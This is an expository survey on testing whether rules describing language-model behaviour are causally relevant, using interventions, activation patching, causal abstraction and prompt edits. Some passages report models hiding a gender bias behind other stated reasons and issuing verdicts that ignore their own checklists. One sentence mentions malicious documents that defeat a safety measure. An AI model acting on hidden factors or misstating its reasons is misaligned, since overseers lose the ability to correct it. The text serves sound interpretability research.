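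The wording of a rule matters even when researchers test it by changing the input, because a rule such as "the model favours women" can refer to several different effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose concepts that might sway a hiring decision, then add or remove each concept in pairs of applications. This model proposed six versions of gender, which differed in details such as whether they changed pronouns, first names ("Neil" to "Neila") or job descriptions ("male Director"). In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, four versions raised women's chances of an interview by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points, and Claude usually didn't give gender as a reason. With the other two, it gave gender as a reason too often for the bias to count as hidden.

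### Whether a model follows its own rules

Models also write down criteria for their own decisions. A prompt may tell a model to fill in a checklist before giving a verdict, so that a doctor or teacher can correct an item and get a new verdict. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verdict depends on the checklist.

The researchers tested 12 open models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion weights on four tasks where a fixed calculation turns the intermediate text into the verdict. They replaced a model's checklist with the correct one if it was wrong, and changed it to imply a different verdict if it was right. The original question stayed in the prompt, and the model had to continue from the edited text as if the text were its own.

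In one example, a model graded a student's explanation of why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. It marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those seven items to false, the model gave a 6, as it should. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over the 12 models.

| Task | Text before the verdict | Verdict fits own text | Verdict fits edited text | Both |
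|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims about a table | Database-style query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first percentage to the last, which is roughly 20 points on three of the tasks. This overstates the effect of editing, because the last percentage requires two successes and would be lower even if edits made no difference. Comparing the first two percentages is fairer, and shows that consistency fell slightly for chemistry grading and by about 15 points for factual claims and programs, but rose for tables.

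A verdict can fail to follow the text because the model can't do the calculation or because it answers from the original question instead. To separate these explanations, Somov and colleagues had eight models pass the text to a tool that computes the verdict. The gap between the first and last percentages then fell below 3 points in most cases, so many of the failures were probably calculation errors. However, the tool also prevents a model from answering directly from the question, so these results don't show what a model relies on when it produces the verdict itself.

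The program task gives the best evidence that models answer without relying on the text. The largest model's answers matched its own trace 74% of the time but an edited trace only 17%. Ignoring a false trace is arguably sensible in this task, because the model could still see the code and was good at predicting what it would do. But a teacher who edits a rubric expects the grade to change. Models also tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which is the opposite of what is useful for human oversight.

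Telling models to treat the edited text as the ultimate truth had mixed effects. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Further training that rewarded following the edits raised the chemistry share to 73%. On factual claims, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share that passed both checks was 29%, so the model got better at the task without relying more on its checklist. All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and the Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so current models may behave differently.

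In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) showed GPT-4 sets of coloured shapes with labels that followed a hidden rule, such as "circle or blue". GPT-4 had to state the rule and then label new shapes. For the 34 rules that need only combinations of AND, OR and NOT, its labels agreed with its stated rule 96.3% of the time, but its final stated rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. Its final stated rule was never equivalent to the true one for 78 harder rules, which involve comparisons such as "same colour as a triangle".

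Loo and colleagues interpret the high agreement as evidence that the same internal representation produces both the stated rule and the labels. However, GPT-4 stated its rule first, so it could have labelled by applying the rule it had just written. A preliminary study from Brown, *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), avoided this problem by having a small Llama 3.1 model label a shape first and state the rule afterwards.

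The study used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. In one run, the model labelled the shape correctly. In the other, the researchers disturbed the input so that the label flipped. They copied activations between the runs, a few layers and positions at a time. If one internal representation produced both the label and the stated rule, some of these patches should change both. For the two rules they report, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", no patch that changed the label also changed the stated rule.

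Two simpler tests suggest that the model made up its rule after the fact. When the researchers gave it a different shape that should get the same label, the stated rule changed about 80% of the time. When they swapped the label it had just given, the rule changed about 90% of the time. The first result is stronger evidence, because the labelled examples stayed the same and the new shape came without a label. In the second test, a model that treats its own label as another example should revise its rule to fit the swapped label.

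The evidence is thin because the researchers ran the patching experiment only once per rule. In their earlier comparison, small models also did poorly when asked to label shapes and state a rule in the same answer. A larger model might use a single internal rule for both tasks.

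## What makes a rule causally relevant

A rule's condition is causally relevant to a behaviour label if changing whether the condition holds, with the rest of the prompt fixed, changes the label for at least some prompts. This definition follows the interventionist theory of causation, whose best-known versions come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the theory's basic idea is that if C causes E, manipulating C in the right way should change E.

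### Observing a condition and setting it

A barometer is the stock example. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so a low reading predicts a storm. But if someone turns the needle to "low" by hand, a storm becomes no more likely. Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator:

P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

The first line describes days on which someone observes a low reading. In the second, someone sets the reading, which cuts its link to the air pressure. Similarly, a rule with condition C has predictive relevance if P(output | C) differs from P(output | not C), and causal relevance if P(output | do(C)) differs from P(output | do(not C)). (Averages can hide effects that cancel out, so it is safer to compare the two versions of each prompt.)

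Woodward adds that an intervention must fully determine whether C holds, must not affect the output except through C, must not result from anything else that affects the output, and must leave the output's other causes unchanged. Suppose an experimenter deletes "asap" from a message. If the deletion also removes "by 5pm today", it removes another possible cause. If it leaves a garbled sentence, the garbling might affect the output. An experimenter who adds "asap" only to tense messages, then compares them with the rest, will confuse the word's effect with the tone's.

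The condition also has to be something one could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we have no coherent idea of turning a raven into a lizard, so it's unclear what "being a raven" could cause on this theory. Some of RuleSHAP's predicates have nearly the same problem. For example, editing a prompt about vaccination can't make vaccination a less common topic.

Language models are unusually easy to experiment on. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but an experimenter can write any prompt and run a model on two versions of it. A sender's mood or job can affect the model only through the text, so confounding comes from properties that occur together in the sampled prompts. For example, people who write "asap" often mention a deadline too, so a rule learner may pick whichever of the two doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

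### The "asap" rule under intervention

The "asap" rule agreed with the model on 92% of messages. Suppose the 150 urgent messages containing "asap" also all mention a deadline, and an experimenter edits some messages and reruns the model. These results, like the earlier counts, are invented.

| Edit | Messages edited | Labels changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "asap" from the urgent messages that contain it | 150 | 9 | 6% |
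| Delete the deadline from the same messages | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Add "asap" to non-urgent messages that lack it | 100 | 3 | 3% |

The model responds mostly to deadlines. To compare observing "asap" with setting it, we can assume the 100 messages are typical of all 770 non-urgent messages without the word, so adding it to all of them would make the model mark about 23 as urgent. We also assume that adding "asap" never makes a message less urgent. The model would then mark 150 + 50 + 23 = 223 of the 1,000 messages urgent if they all contained "asap", and 141 + 50 = 191 if none did.

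| | With "asap" | Without "asap" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: P(urgent given the condition) | 83.3% | 6.1% | 77.2 points |
| Set: P(urgent given do(condition)) | 22.3% | 19.1% | 3.2 points |

Almost all of the rule's predictive power comes from properties that accompany the word "asap", such as deadlines. A larger sample of the same kind of messages would not reveal this, because the word and the deadlines would still occur together.

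Strictly speaking, "asap" is causally relevant, since it changes some labels. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a similarly permissive definition, under which one variable depends on another if changing the second changes the first for at least one setting of the remaining variables. By that standard, nearly every word is probably relevant to a large model, because it could change the output on some borderline prompt. The flip rate is more informative than a yes or no, especially when compared with the flip rate for a rival condition.

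Even so, a low flip rate can mislead. At least 21 of the 150 messages keep their label when the experimenter deletes either "asap" or the deadline, but one or both cues may still matter in those messages.

### When either cue is enough

Suppose a second model marks a message urgent if it contains "asap" or mentions a deadline. On the 150 messages that have both, deleting only "asap" never changes the label because the deadline is still there, and deleting only the deadline never changes it because "asap" is still there. An experimenter who tried only these two edits would conclude that neither cue has any effect, though together they fully determine the output.

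An outcome is overdetermined when several conditions hold at once and each would be enough for it without the others. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that interventions on neural networks will systematically miss such causes. It traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

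The experimenter can find these causes only by deleting both cues together or by inserting one cue into a message that has neither. The table compares the second model with a third model that requires both cues.

| Edit | Model using OR | Model using AND |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "asap" from a message with both cues | stays urgent | becomes non-urgent |
| Delete both cues | becomes non-urgent | becomes non-urgent |
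| Add "asap" to a message with neither cue | becomes urgent | stays non-urgent |
| Add "asap" to a message with only a deadline | already urgent | becomes urgent |

Deleting one cue does not reveal the causes in the OR model, and inserting one cue into an otherwise neutral message does not reveal them in the AND model. A test that uses only deletions or only insertions is therefore biased towards one kind of rule.

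Geneticists face the same problem when a backup gene takes over from a disabled one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they solve it by holding the backup gene inactive and then varying the first gene. The equivalent here is to delete the deadline, then compare the message with and without "asap".

Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical as cues are added, since ten cues give 1,024 combinations for each message. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate speech detection, changes groups of words at once and uses each result to assess several words. It scores a word by the average change in prediction over the groups that contain it, weighted by group size. This can detect overdetermined causes, but it also gives some credit to an irrelevant word when other words in its group affect the prediction.

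A more general way to handle such cases comes from a widespread view in philosophy that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. In the OR model, the set containing only "asap" is sufficient, and removing "asap" makes it insufficient, so "asap" counts as a cause even when there is also a deadline. The details are harder to settle, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two interpretations of necessity to get twelve definitions of causation.

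### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Rules are easier to compare with numbers. In the definitions that *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) uses, with C for the condition and B for the behaviour label,

necessity = P(B would be 0 under do(C = 0), given that C = 1 and B = 1)

sufficiency = P(B would be 1 under do(C = 1), given that C = 0 and B = 0)

Necessity is the flip rate when the condition is removed from cases where it and the behaviour are both present, and sufficiency is the flip rate when the condition is added to cases where both are absent. In the first model, "asap" has a necessity of 9/150 = 6% and a sufficiency of about 3%. In the second model, it has a necessity of 0% for the 150 messages with both cues but a sufficiency of 100%. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl treats necessity and sufficiency as independent aspects of causation and argues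 that explanations should use both.

A third quantity is the share of all messages that would be urgent with the condition and non-urgent without it. For "asap" in the first model, this share is (9 + 23)/1,000 = 3.2%, which equals the difference between the two "do" probabilities above.

In most sciences, researchers can only find a range for these quantities, because nobody observes the same case both with and without the cause. With a language model, they can test each case both ways and count the results, provided they switch off the randomness in its answers. The percentages still depend on the sample. In the OR model, the necessity of "asap" rises from 0% to 50% if half of the urgent messages with "asap" have no deadline.

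Some papers define sufficiency and necessity without interventions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines sufficiency as P(output | condition) and necessity as P(condition | output), and likens them to precision and recall. By these definitions, "asap" is 83% sufficient and 75% necessary in the original 1,000 messages, compared with 3% and 6% when measured with interventions. Readers need to know which definitions a paper uses, because the higher figures show only that the rule fits.

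### Three claims about a rule

Someone who calls a rule "causal" could mean any of three things, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The property in the condition affects the output. For example, removing a deadline from the message changes the label.
2. An internal variable that stands for the property carries the effect. The message still mentions a deadline, but changing the activations that represent it changes the label.
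3. The model combines such variables as the rule does. For example, it represents "asap" and the deadline separately, then computes OR.

Prompt edits can establish only that a property affects the output. One program might check for each cue and apply OR, while another counts the cues and checks whether the total is above zero. They give the same answer to every prompt, so no prompt edit can distinguish them. *Causal Abstraction* similarly notes that LIME, the word-removal method that CLoVE uses, gives the same explanation for any two models with identical behaviour, even if they work differently inside. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore conclude that LIME reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input and output.

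An internal variable that carries an effect is a mediator. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, illustrate this with weather, forecasts and umbrellas. Rain might make people take an umbrella directly or because the forecast mentioned it. To measure the forecast's part, they compare

E[umbrella | rain] − E[umbrella | rain, do(forecast = sun)]

where E is the average, here the share of people who take an umbrella. If 80% do on rainy days (an invented figure), but only 30% would if someone forced the weather station to forecast sun, the forecast accounts for 50 points. The equivalent test on a language model keeps the deadline in the prompt and sets the internal variable to its value for a message without one.

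*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies this kind of test to 29 grammar tasks. One task uses pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The researchers ran a model on both phrases, then replaced only the component of the first phrase's activation along a single direction, chosen to represent singular or plural, with the same component from the second. If the model then prefers "are", although the prompt still contains "author", the direction has at least some effect on the model's choice of verb.

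Showing that a property changes an activation and that the activation changes the output does not prove that the property changes the output, because causal dependence doesn't always carry over from one step to the next. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also discusses this problem. In the counting program, deleting "asap" from a message with both cues lowers the count from 2 to 1 but does not change the label, even though setting the count to 0 does. Geng and colleagues showed that masking a word can switch a neuron's predicate off, but even if ablating that neuron changed the model's answer, this would not prove that the word affects the answer.

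A property can also affect the internal state without an overall effect on the output. For example, "asap" might make a message look more urgent but also more like spam, with the two effects cancelling out. Deleting the word would leave the output unchanged, but deleting it while holding the internal spam variable fixed would reveal the word's effect on urgency.

### Causal abstraction

To test whether a model combines its internal variables as a rule does, researchers use the theory of causal abstraction. They treat both the rule and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a formula for computing each from others. An alignment assigns a part of the network to each variable in the rule. The rule is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result into the rule's terms always gives the same answer as translating first and then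 intervening on the rule.

The usual intervention is an interchange, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a base input but replaces the value of one internal part with its value from a run on a source input. The experimenter then makes the matching swap in the rule and checks whether the model and the rule give the same output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain this with the rule "p AND q" and a tiny network that has two internal units:

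h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs:

| p | q | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The rule's fidelity is therefore 100%. To test whether h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q, we can use p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source, and replace the base's value for p with the source's. The rule then has p = 1 and q = 1, so it gives "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the total is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and the answer is "false". Because the two answers differ, the rule is not an abstraction of the network under this alignment.

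The fault is in the alignment, because each unit mixes p and q. Two different combinations of the units separate them:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

The equalities are exact before rounding. This amounts to rotating the axes by 20 degrees. Swapping y₁ instead of h₁ puts the network in the same state as when p = 1 and q = 1, so it answers "true", as the rule predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer. A failed test may therefore mean only that the researcher looked at the wrong parts of the network.

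### Scoring the swaps

Real networks rarely match a rule perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the rule and the network give the same output. Fidelity is the special case in which the base and source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

Interchange intervention accuracy can be misleadingly high for the same reason as fidelity. The AND network allows 32 swaps of a single variable (four bases, four sources and two variables), and even the wrong alignment passes 30 of them, or 94%. The rule predicts a changed answer for only eight of the 32, so a network part with no effect would score 75%. It helps to report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the output and swaps that should not.

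The score also depends on which swaps the researcher tries, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which to try. Trying them all is possible only for small tasks. One toy task in *Causal Abstraction*, with four positions and three shapes, has 81 inputs but 531,441 ways to swap two variables from separate sources. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats 100% accuracy as exact abstraction, but for a language model that figure can cover only the swaps someone has tested.

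For larger networks, Geiger, Wu and colleagues automate the search for the right combinations of units. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a rotation until swaps in the network produce the outputs the rule predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies causal abstraction to the language model Alpaca and treats an algorithm as a faithful interpretation only relative to a particular alignment.

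A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a variable means what its name suggests. Geiger, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. They found a part of the model that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". But that part held separate representations of the two words instead of the relation between them. In a network trained on a task about whether pairs of objects match, they could not break the variables down in this way, which is better evidence that the network represents the relation itself.

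The search can also be too powerful, as Arora and colleagues confirmed, because it can make a model produce arbitrary outputs, including ones unrelated to the property under study. In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, directions found by the search had an average effect of 9.95 on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. Directions from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the property from activations, scored 3.42. After an adjustment for how well each method could impose arbitrary answers, the search scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. A high interchange score therefore needs to be compared with the score for a made-up rule that there is no reason to expect the model to follow.

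### Same answers, different reasons

Two models can give the same answers while responding to different parts of the prompt. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Surrogate Fidelity* because outsiders who cannot inspect a closed model often study an open one instead. The surrogates in this paper are therefore other language models rather than rules. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

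For each prompt, they recorded a model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of "yes" to its probability of "no". They then deleted one sentence or word at a time and recorded how the log-odds changed. Each number below is the median r² over pairs of models. An r² of 1 means a straight line predicts one model's values perfectly from the other's, and 0 means it doesn't help predict them at all. The last three rows cover only open models.

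| What they compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Effect of each deletion on the log-odds | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each part | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 |
| Alignment of that change with the yes–no direction | 0.201 | 0.019 |

Models differed much more in which parts of the prompt affected their answers than in the answers themselves. Similar internals were not a good sign that the same parts mattered. Models attended to the same sentences, but attention in one model had an r² of only 0.002 with the effects of deletions in another. A deletion also changed the models' internal vectors by similar amounts, but often had different effects on their answers.

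The gap between the first two rows partly reflects agreement on easy answers, because two models that both answer correctly will have similar log-odds just from separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the r² was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for deletion effects. Among those whose correct answer is "no", it was 0.407 for log-odds and 0.429 for deletion effects. When both models were right, agreement was higher on deletion effects than on log-odds. The safer conclusion is that measuring agreement on answers cannot replace measuring agreement on causes.

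A surrogate model can still be useful for some prompts. When one sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the most influential passage sentence for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the remaining prompts, Qwen succeeded only 47% of the time. These models are all fairly old. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models do not provide the necessary probabilities.

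The deletions test only whether parts of the input affect the output. Like all tests that delete one part at a time, they can also make two sentences appear unimportant when each supports the same answer.

### Keeping only the parts a rule names

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for rules. They studied transformers that take a table with labels on only some rows and predict the remaining labels without further training. These transformers are not language models.

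Their standard for a faithful surrogate has four parts. The rule's predicted probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more, and its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's. Its answers must agree with the model's at a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of at least 0.8. The rule must also still hold under an intervention that preserves only the components it names. The first three parts measure fit, while the fourth tests whether the named components are sufficient for the model's behaviour, so a rule that merely correlates with the real mechanism should fail it.

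For the model TabPFNv2, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, with each row's vote weighted by the attention it receives at layer 9. For TabICLv2, the rule averages the internal vectors of the rows in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new row. The TabPFNv2 rule met the full standard on 40 of 49 data sets, and the TabICLv2 rule met it on 43. A voting rule for a third model, Mitra, did not meet the standard because its accuracy was on average 4.5 points below the model's. That seems a little inconsistent, since the average gap for TabPFNv2's rule was 5.0 points in another of the paper's comparisons.

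In their main intervention on TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues made the attention at layer 9 uniform, so that every labelled row had equal weight. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, about the same as always guessing the most common class. This shows that the attention pattern is necessary, but not that it is sufficient, because the intervention removed the pattern instead of keeping it and removing everything else. They acknowledge that MLPs in the last few layers may also contribute when there are many classes.

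Models with nearly equal accuracy can need different rules. All three models have an accuracy of about 0.86, but when each model's rule was applied to the others, TabPFNv2's vote lowered TabICLv2's accuracy by about 40 points, and TabICLv2's class averages lowered TabPFNv2's by 33.

Biloš and colleagues write that their rules "are not claims about internal computation", only simple descriptions of behaviour that experiments could refute. This seems too modest for the TabPFNv2 rule, which refers to a specific layer, because interfering with that layer has the expected effect. The rule also correctly predicts that changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention corrupts the vote and lowers the model's accuracy.

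## Testing a rule by changing the prompt

Editing the prompt is the simplest way to test whether a rule's condition is causally relevant, and it needs only black-box access. However, it is hard to change the condition without changing something else that affects the answer.

### Moving a phrase into neutral text

In *DISCO*, Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts, phrases that push a text classifier towards one label regardless of the rest of the text. They studied BERT and two other small classifiers of a kind that predates ChatGPT.

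In one toy example, every book review in the training data is positive and every film review is negative. A classifier trained on these reviews may label "this book is badly written" as positive, because "this book" appeared only in positive reviews.

The method first lists phrases that are common in the training data. For one set of film reviews, these were phrases of 4 to 10 tokens that occurred in at least 20 reviews. It then measures how strongly each phrase s goes with a prediction y, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

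NPMI(s; y) = log[P(y | s) / P(y)] / [−log P(s, y)]

P(y | s) is the share of texts containing the phrase that get prediction y, P(y) is the share of all texts that get it, and P(s, y) is the share of all texts that have both. The score is −1 if the phrase and the prediction never occur together, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For "asap" and "urgent" in the earlier example, it is log(0.833 / 0.2) / [−log 0.15], or about 0.75, which is high even though the word had little effect on the model.

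The last step, the causal test, keeps the phrase but replaces the rest of the text with neutral contexts, which are passages from the training data that the classifier rates as about equally likely to have either label. For example, "this book" might be joined to "is on the table" or "was played in the cinema". If the average prediction for the original label is still above 0.7, the phrase becomes a rule. Changing the context separates the phrase from the words that usually accompany it, such as the deadlines that accompany "asap".

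The table shows how many phrases survived each step.

| Data set | Common phrases | After NPMI | After neutral contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims and evidence) | 272 | 79 | 77 |

The causal test removed three-quarters of the remaining phrases on SST-2 but only 2% to 3% on MultiRC and CLIMATE-FEVER. Some rules that passed are clearly bad reasons for a prediction. For example, BERT learned from the Movies data that "this film" indicates a negative review.

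Zhang and colleagues also planted shortcuts by adding nonsense such as "ike hurricane october precipitation" to the start of training texts. They varied the share of texts that contained a planted phrase (20% or 80%) and how often the phrase came with the same label (60% or 90%). When both were at the higher level, the method found the planted phrases in every data set except SST-2.

This shows that the method can find real shortcuts, but it hardly tests the neutral-context step, which is meant to reject phrases that predict a label without influencing it. Testing that step would require a planted phrase known to have no effect. In a separate comparison, the step barely changed how well the rules agreed with LIME's scores for individual words. Agreement rose from 0.836 to 0.839 on SST-2 and fell from 0.923 to 0.913 on Movies.

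### From neutral texts to ordinary ones

A phrase that passes in neutral contexts can change the label of a borderline text but may rarely change the label of an ordinary one. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, where 0 means a 50% chance of "positive". A phrase that adds 0.85 raises a neutral text's chance from 50% to 70%, just enough to pass. The same phrase raises the chance to only 4.6% in a review that would otherwise have a 2% chance of being called positive.

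That example assumes the phrase contributes the same amount everywhere. If its effect depends on the rest of the text, neutral contexts can be more misleading. For example, "asap" will fail the test if the model requires both "asap" and a deadline, because a neutral context is unlikely to mention a deadline.

The spliced texts are also often garbled. To test whether "was supposed to be" makes an LSTM network predict a negative review, the method produced "i was supposed to be when or how this movie will be released". If the network tends to classify garbled text as negative, every rule that predicts "negative" will look better than it should. Splicing random phrases into the same places would show how large this effect is.

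Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neutral contexts are a narrow sample and may differ from the training texts. Deleting the phrase from real reviews would be a useful additional test, because it would show whether the phrase is necessary as well as sufficient.

### Adding and removing whole documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and puts them in the prompt. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) learn rules about which documents lead to which answers. Their predicates have the form "document 2 is in the prompt", so an experimenter can make one true or false by adding or removing a document, without rewriting any sentences. They learn every rule from such interventions, without first fitting rules to recorded answers.

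The user chooses a behaviour label, such as "recommends an ineffective treatment". A retention rule names a set of documents and holds if the model shows the behaviour in every prompt that includes them all. An omission rule holds if the model shows the behaviour in every prompt that omits all the documents it names. With three documents, the retention rule "document 2 leads to an ineffective treatment" must hold for four prompts: document 2 alone, with document 1, with document 3, and with both.

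Ten documents can be combined in 1,024 ways, so Rorseth and colleagues try to avoid querying the model on every combination. To find retention rules, their search starts with every document present and then removes more and more of them. Suppose there are four documents and the behaviour disappears when document 4 is removed. Any rule that doesn't name document 4 would wrongly predict the behaviour for that prompt, so the search can skip the other seven combinations of documents 1 to 3, including the empty one.

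Rorseth and colleagues adapted this pruning from Apriori, a 1994 algorithm for finding products that people often buy together. If few shopping baskets contain bread and milk, few can contain bread, milk and eggs, so Apriori skips every larger set that includes the rare pair. Rorseth and colleagues apply similar logic in the opposite direction, from larger sets to smaller ones. At the end, they keep only the shortest rules, since a rule about document 2 makes a rule about documents 2 and 3 redundant.

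The pruning requires no assumption about how documents interact, because it follows from the requirement that a rule have no exceptions. That requirement is hard to meet when a model's answers vary. A retention rule that names two of ten documents has to hold for 256 prompts. If the model shows the behaviour 98% of the time on each prompt, the chance that it does so on all 256 is about 0.6%. Rorseth and colleagues suggest that future work could allow some exceptions.

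### How many queries the search saves

They tested the search with GPT-5 mini on 50 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two documents. They also included up to eight irrelevant documents, then looked for retention rules that predict a correct answer and omission rules that predict a wrong one.

Given ten documents, two of them necessary, an ideal model would answer correctly only when it had both, which happens in 256 of the 1,024 combinations. The search for retention rules would query those 256 combinations and two that fail, 258 in total. The search for omission rules would need 769 queries, because leaving out either necessary document is enough to cause a wrong answer.

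The results were the opposite, with about 500 queries for retention rules and 250 for omission rules. GPT-5 mini often answered correctly without both documents, either because it guessed from what it learned in training or because a supposedly irrelevant document helped. For example, for a question about whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, some of the extra documents gave early release dates for Beastie Boys songs.

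Rorseth and colleagues count such unexpected rules as errors when they compare the results with HotpotQA's labels, but the rules may still describe the model correctly. Some may be misleading, however, because the program returned "N/A" for prompts without documents instead of querying the model. If a model already knew an answer and gave it whenever the prompt contained any document, the search would report a separate rule for every document, although none of them mattered. Querying the model without documents would fix this.

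This design handles overdetermination well, because the search reports a separate retention rule for each document that is enough on its own. But it can't express suppression, because the method does not allow rules that mix presence and absence. For example, if document 3 corrects a mistake in document 2, the right rule is "document 2 AND NOT document 3".

The number of combinations doubles with each document, so the full search is practical only up to about ten documents. For larger sets, Rorseth and colleagues suggest testing groups of documents, discarding groups that don't appear in any rule and splitting the rest. In their example, this takes at most 78 queries to find two malicious documents, out of 50, that together defeat a safety measure. Unlike the full search, this method doesn't guarantee that the final rule has no exceptions, because it doesn't test the pair with every combination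 of the discarded documents.

Adding a document also lengthens the prompt and moves other text, which might affect the answer whatever the document says. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (2026) controls for this with sham edits that match the real ones in length and position. With this control, on questions a model had got wrong, adding supporting evidence had an effect of 22 percentage points, and deleting passages that gave no support had an effect of 10 points. The content of the documents therefore affected the answers.

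### Scoring explanations by their predictions

Prompt edits can also test an explanation written in words, because the explanation implies which edits would change the model's behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such tests in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using behaviours that nobody had deliberately put into the model.

The prompts came mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the model under study answered each one 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 read the answers and looked for unexpected behaviours that appeared in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour, it wrote a yes-or-no question that another model used to label every answer. Opus then tried about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new answers for each, and wrote an explanation. A judge model scored how well the experiments supported the explanation, and only well-supported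 cases were kept. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, to explain some code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually treated max as the upper limit and gave the range as 2 to 9. The table shows how often it made this mistake after various edits to the prompt.

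| Prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the other code | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Gemma gave 26 wrong answers out of 30 with the original names and 1 out of 30 with "a" and "b". Renaming only one of the two also removes most of the errors, so most of them depend on both names being present. "Upper" and "lower" still cause many errors, which suggests that Gemma responds to the idea of a range and not just to two particular words.

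The written explanation is less reliable than the measurements. According to the explanation, Gemma was not avoiding criticism of the code, yet asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't treat explanations as correct answers. They use the experiments to produce claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they exclude anything in between, such as the 44-point effect of asking for bugs.

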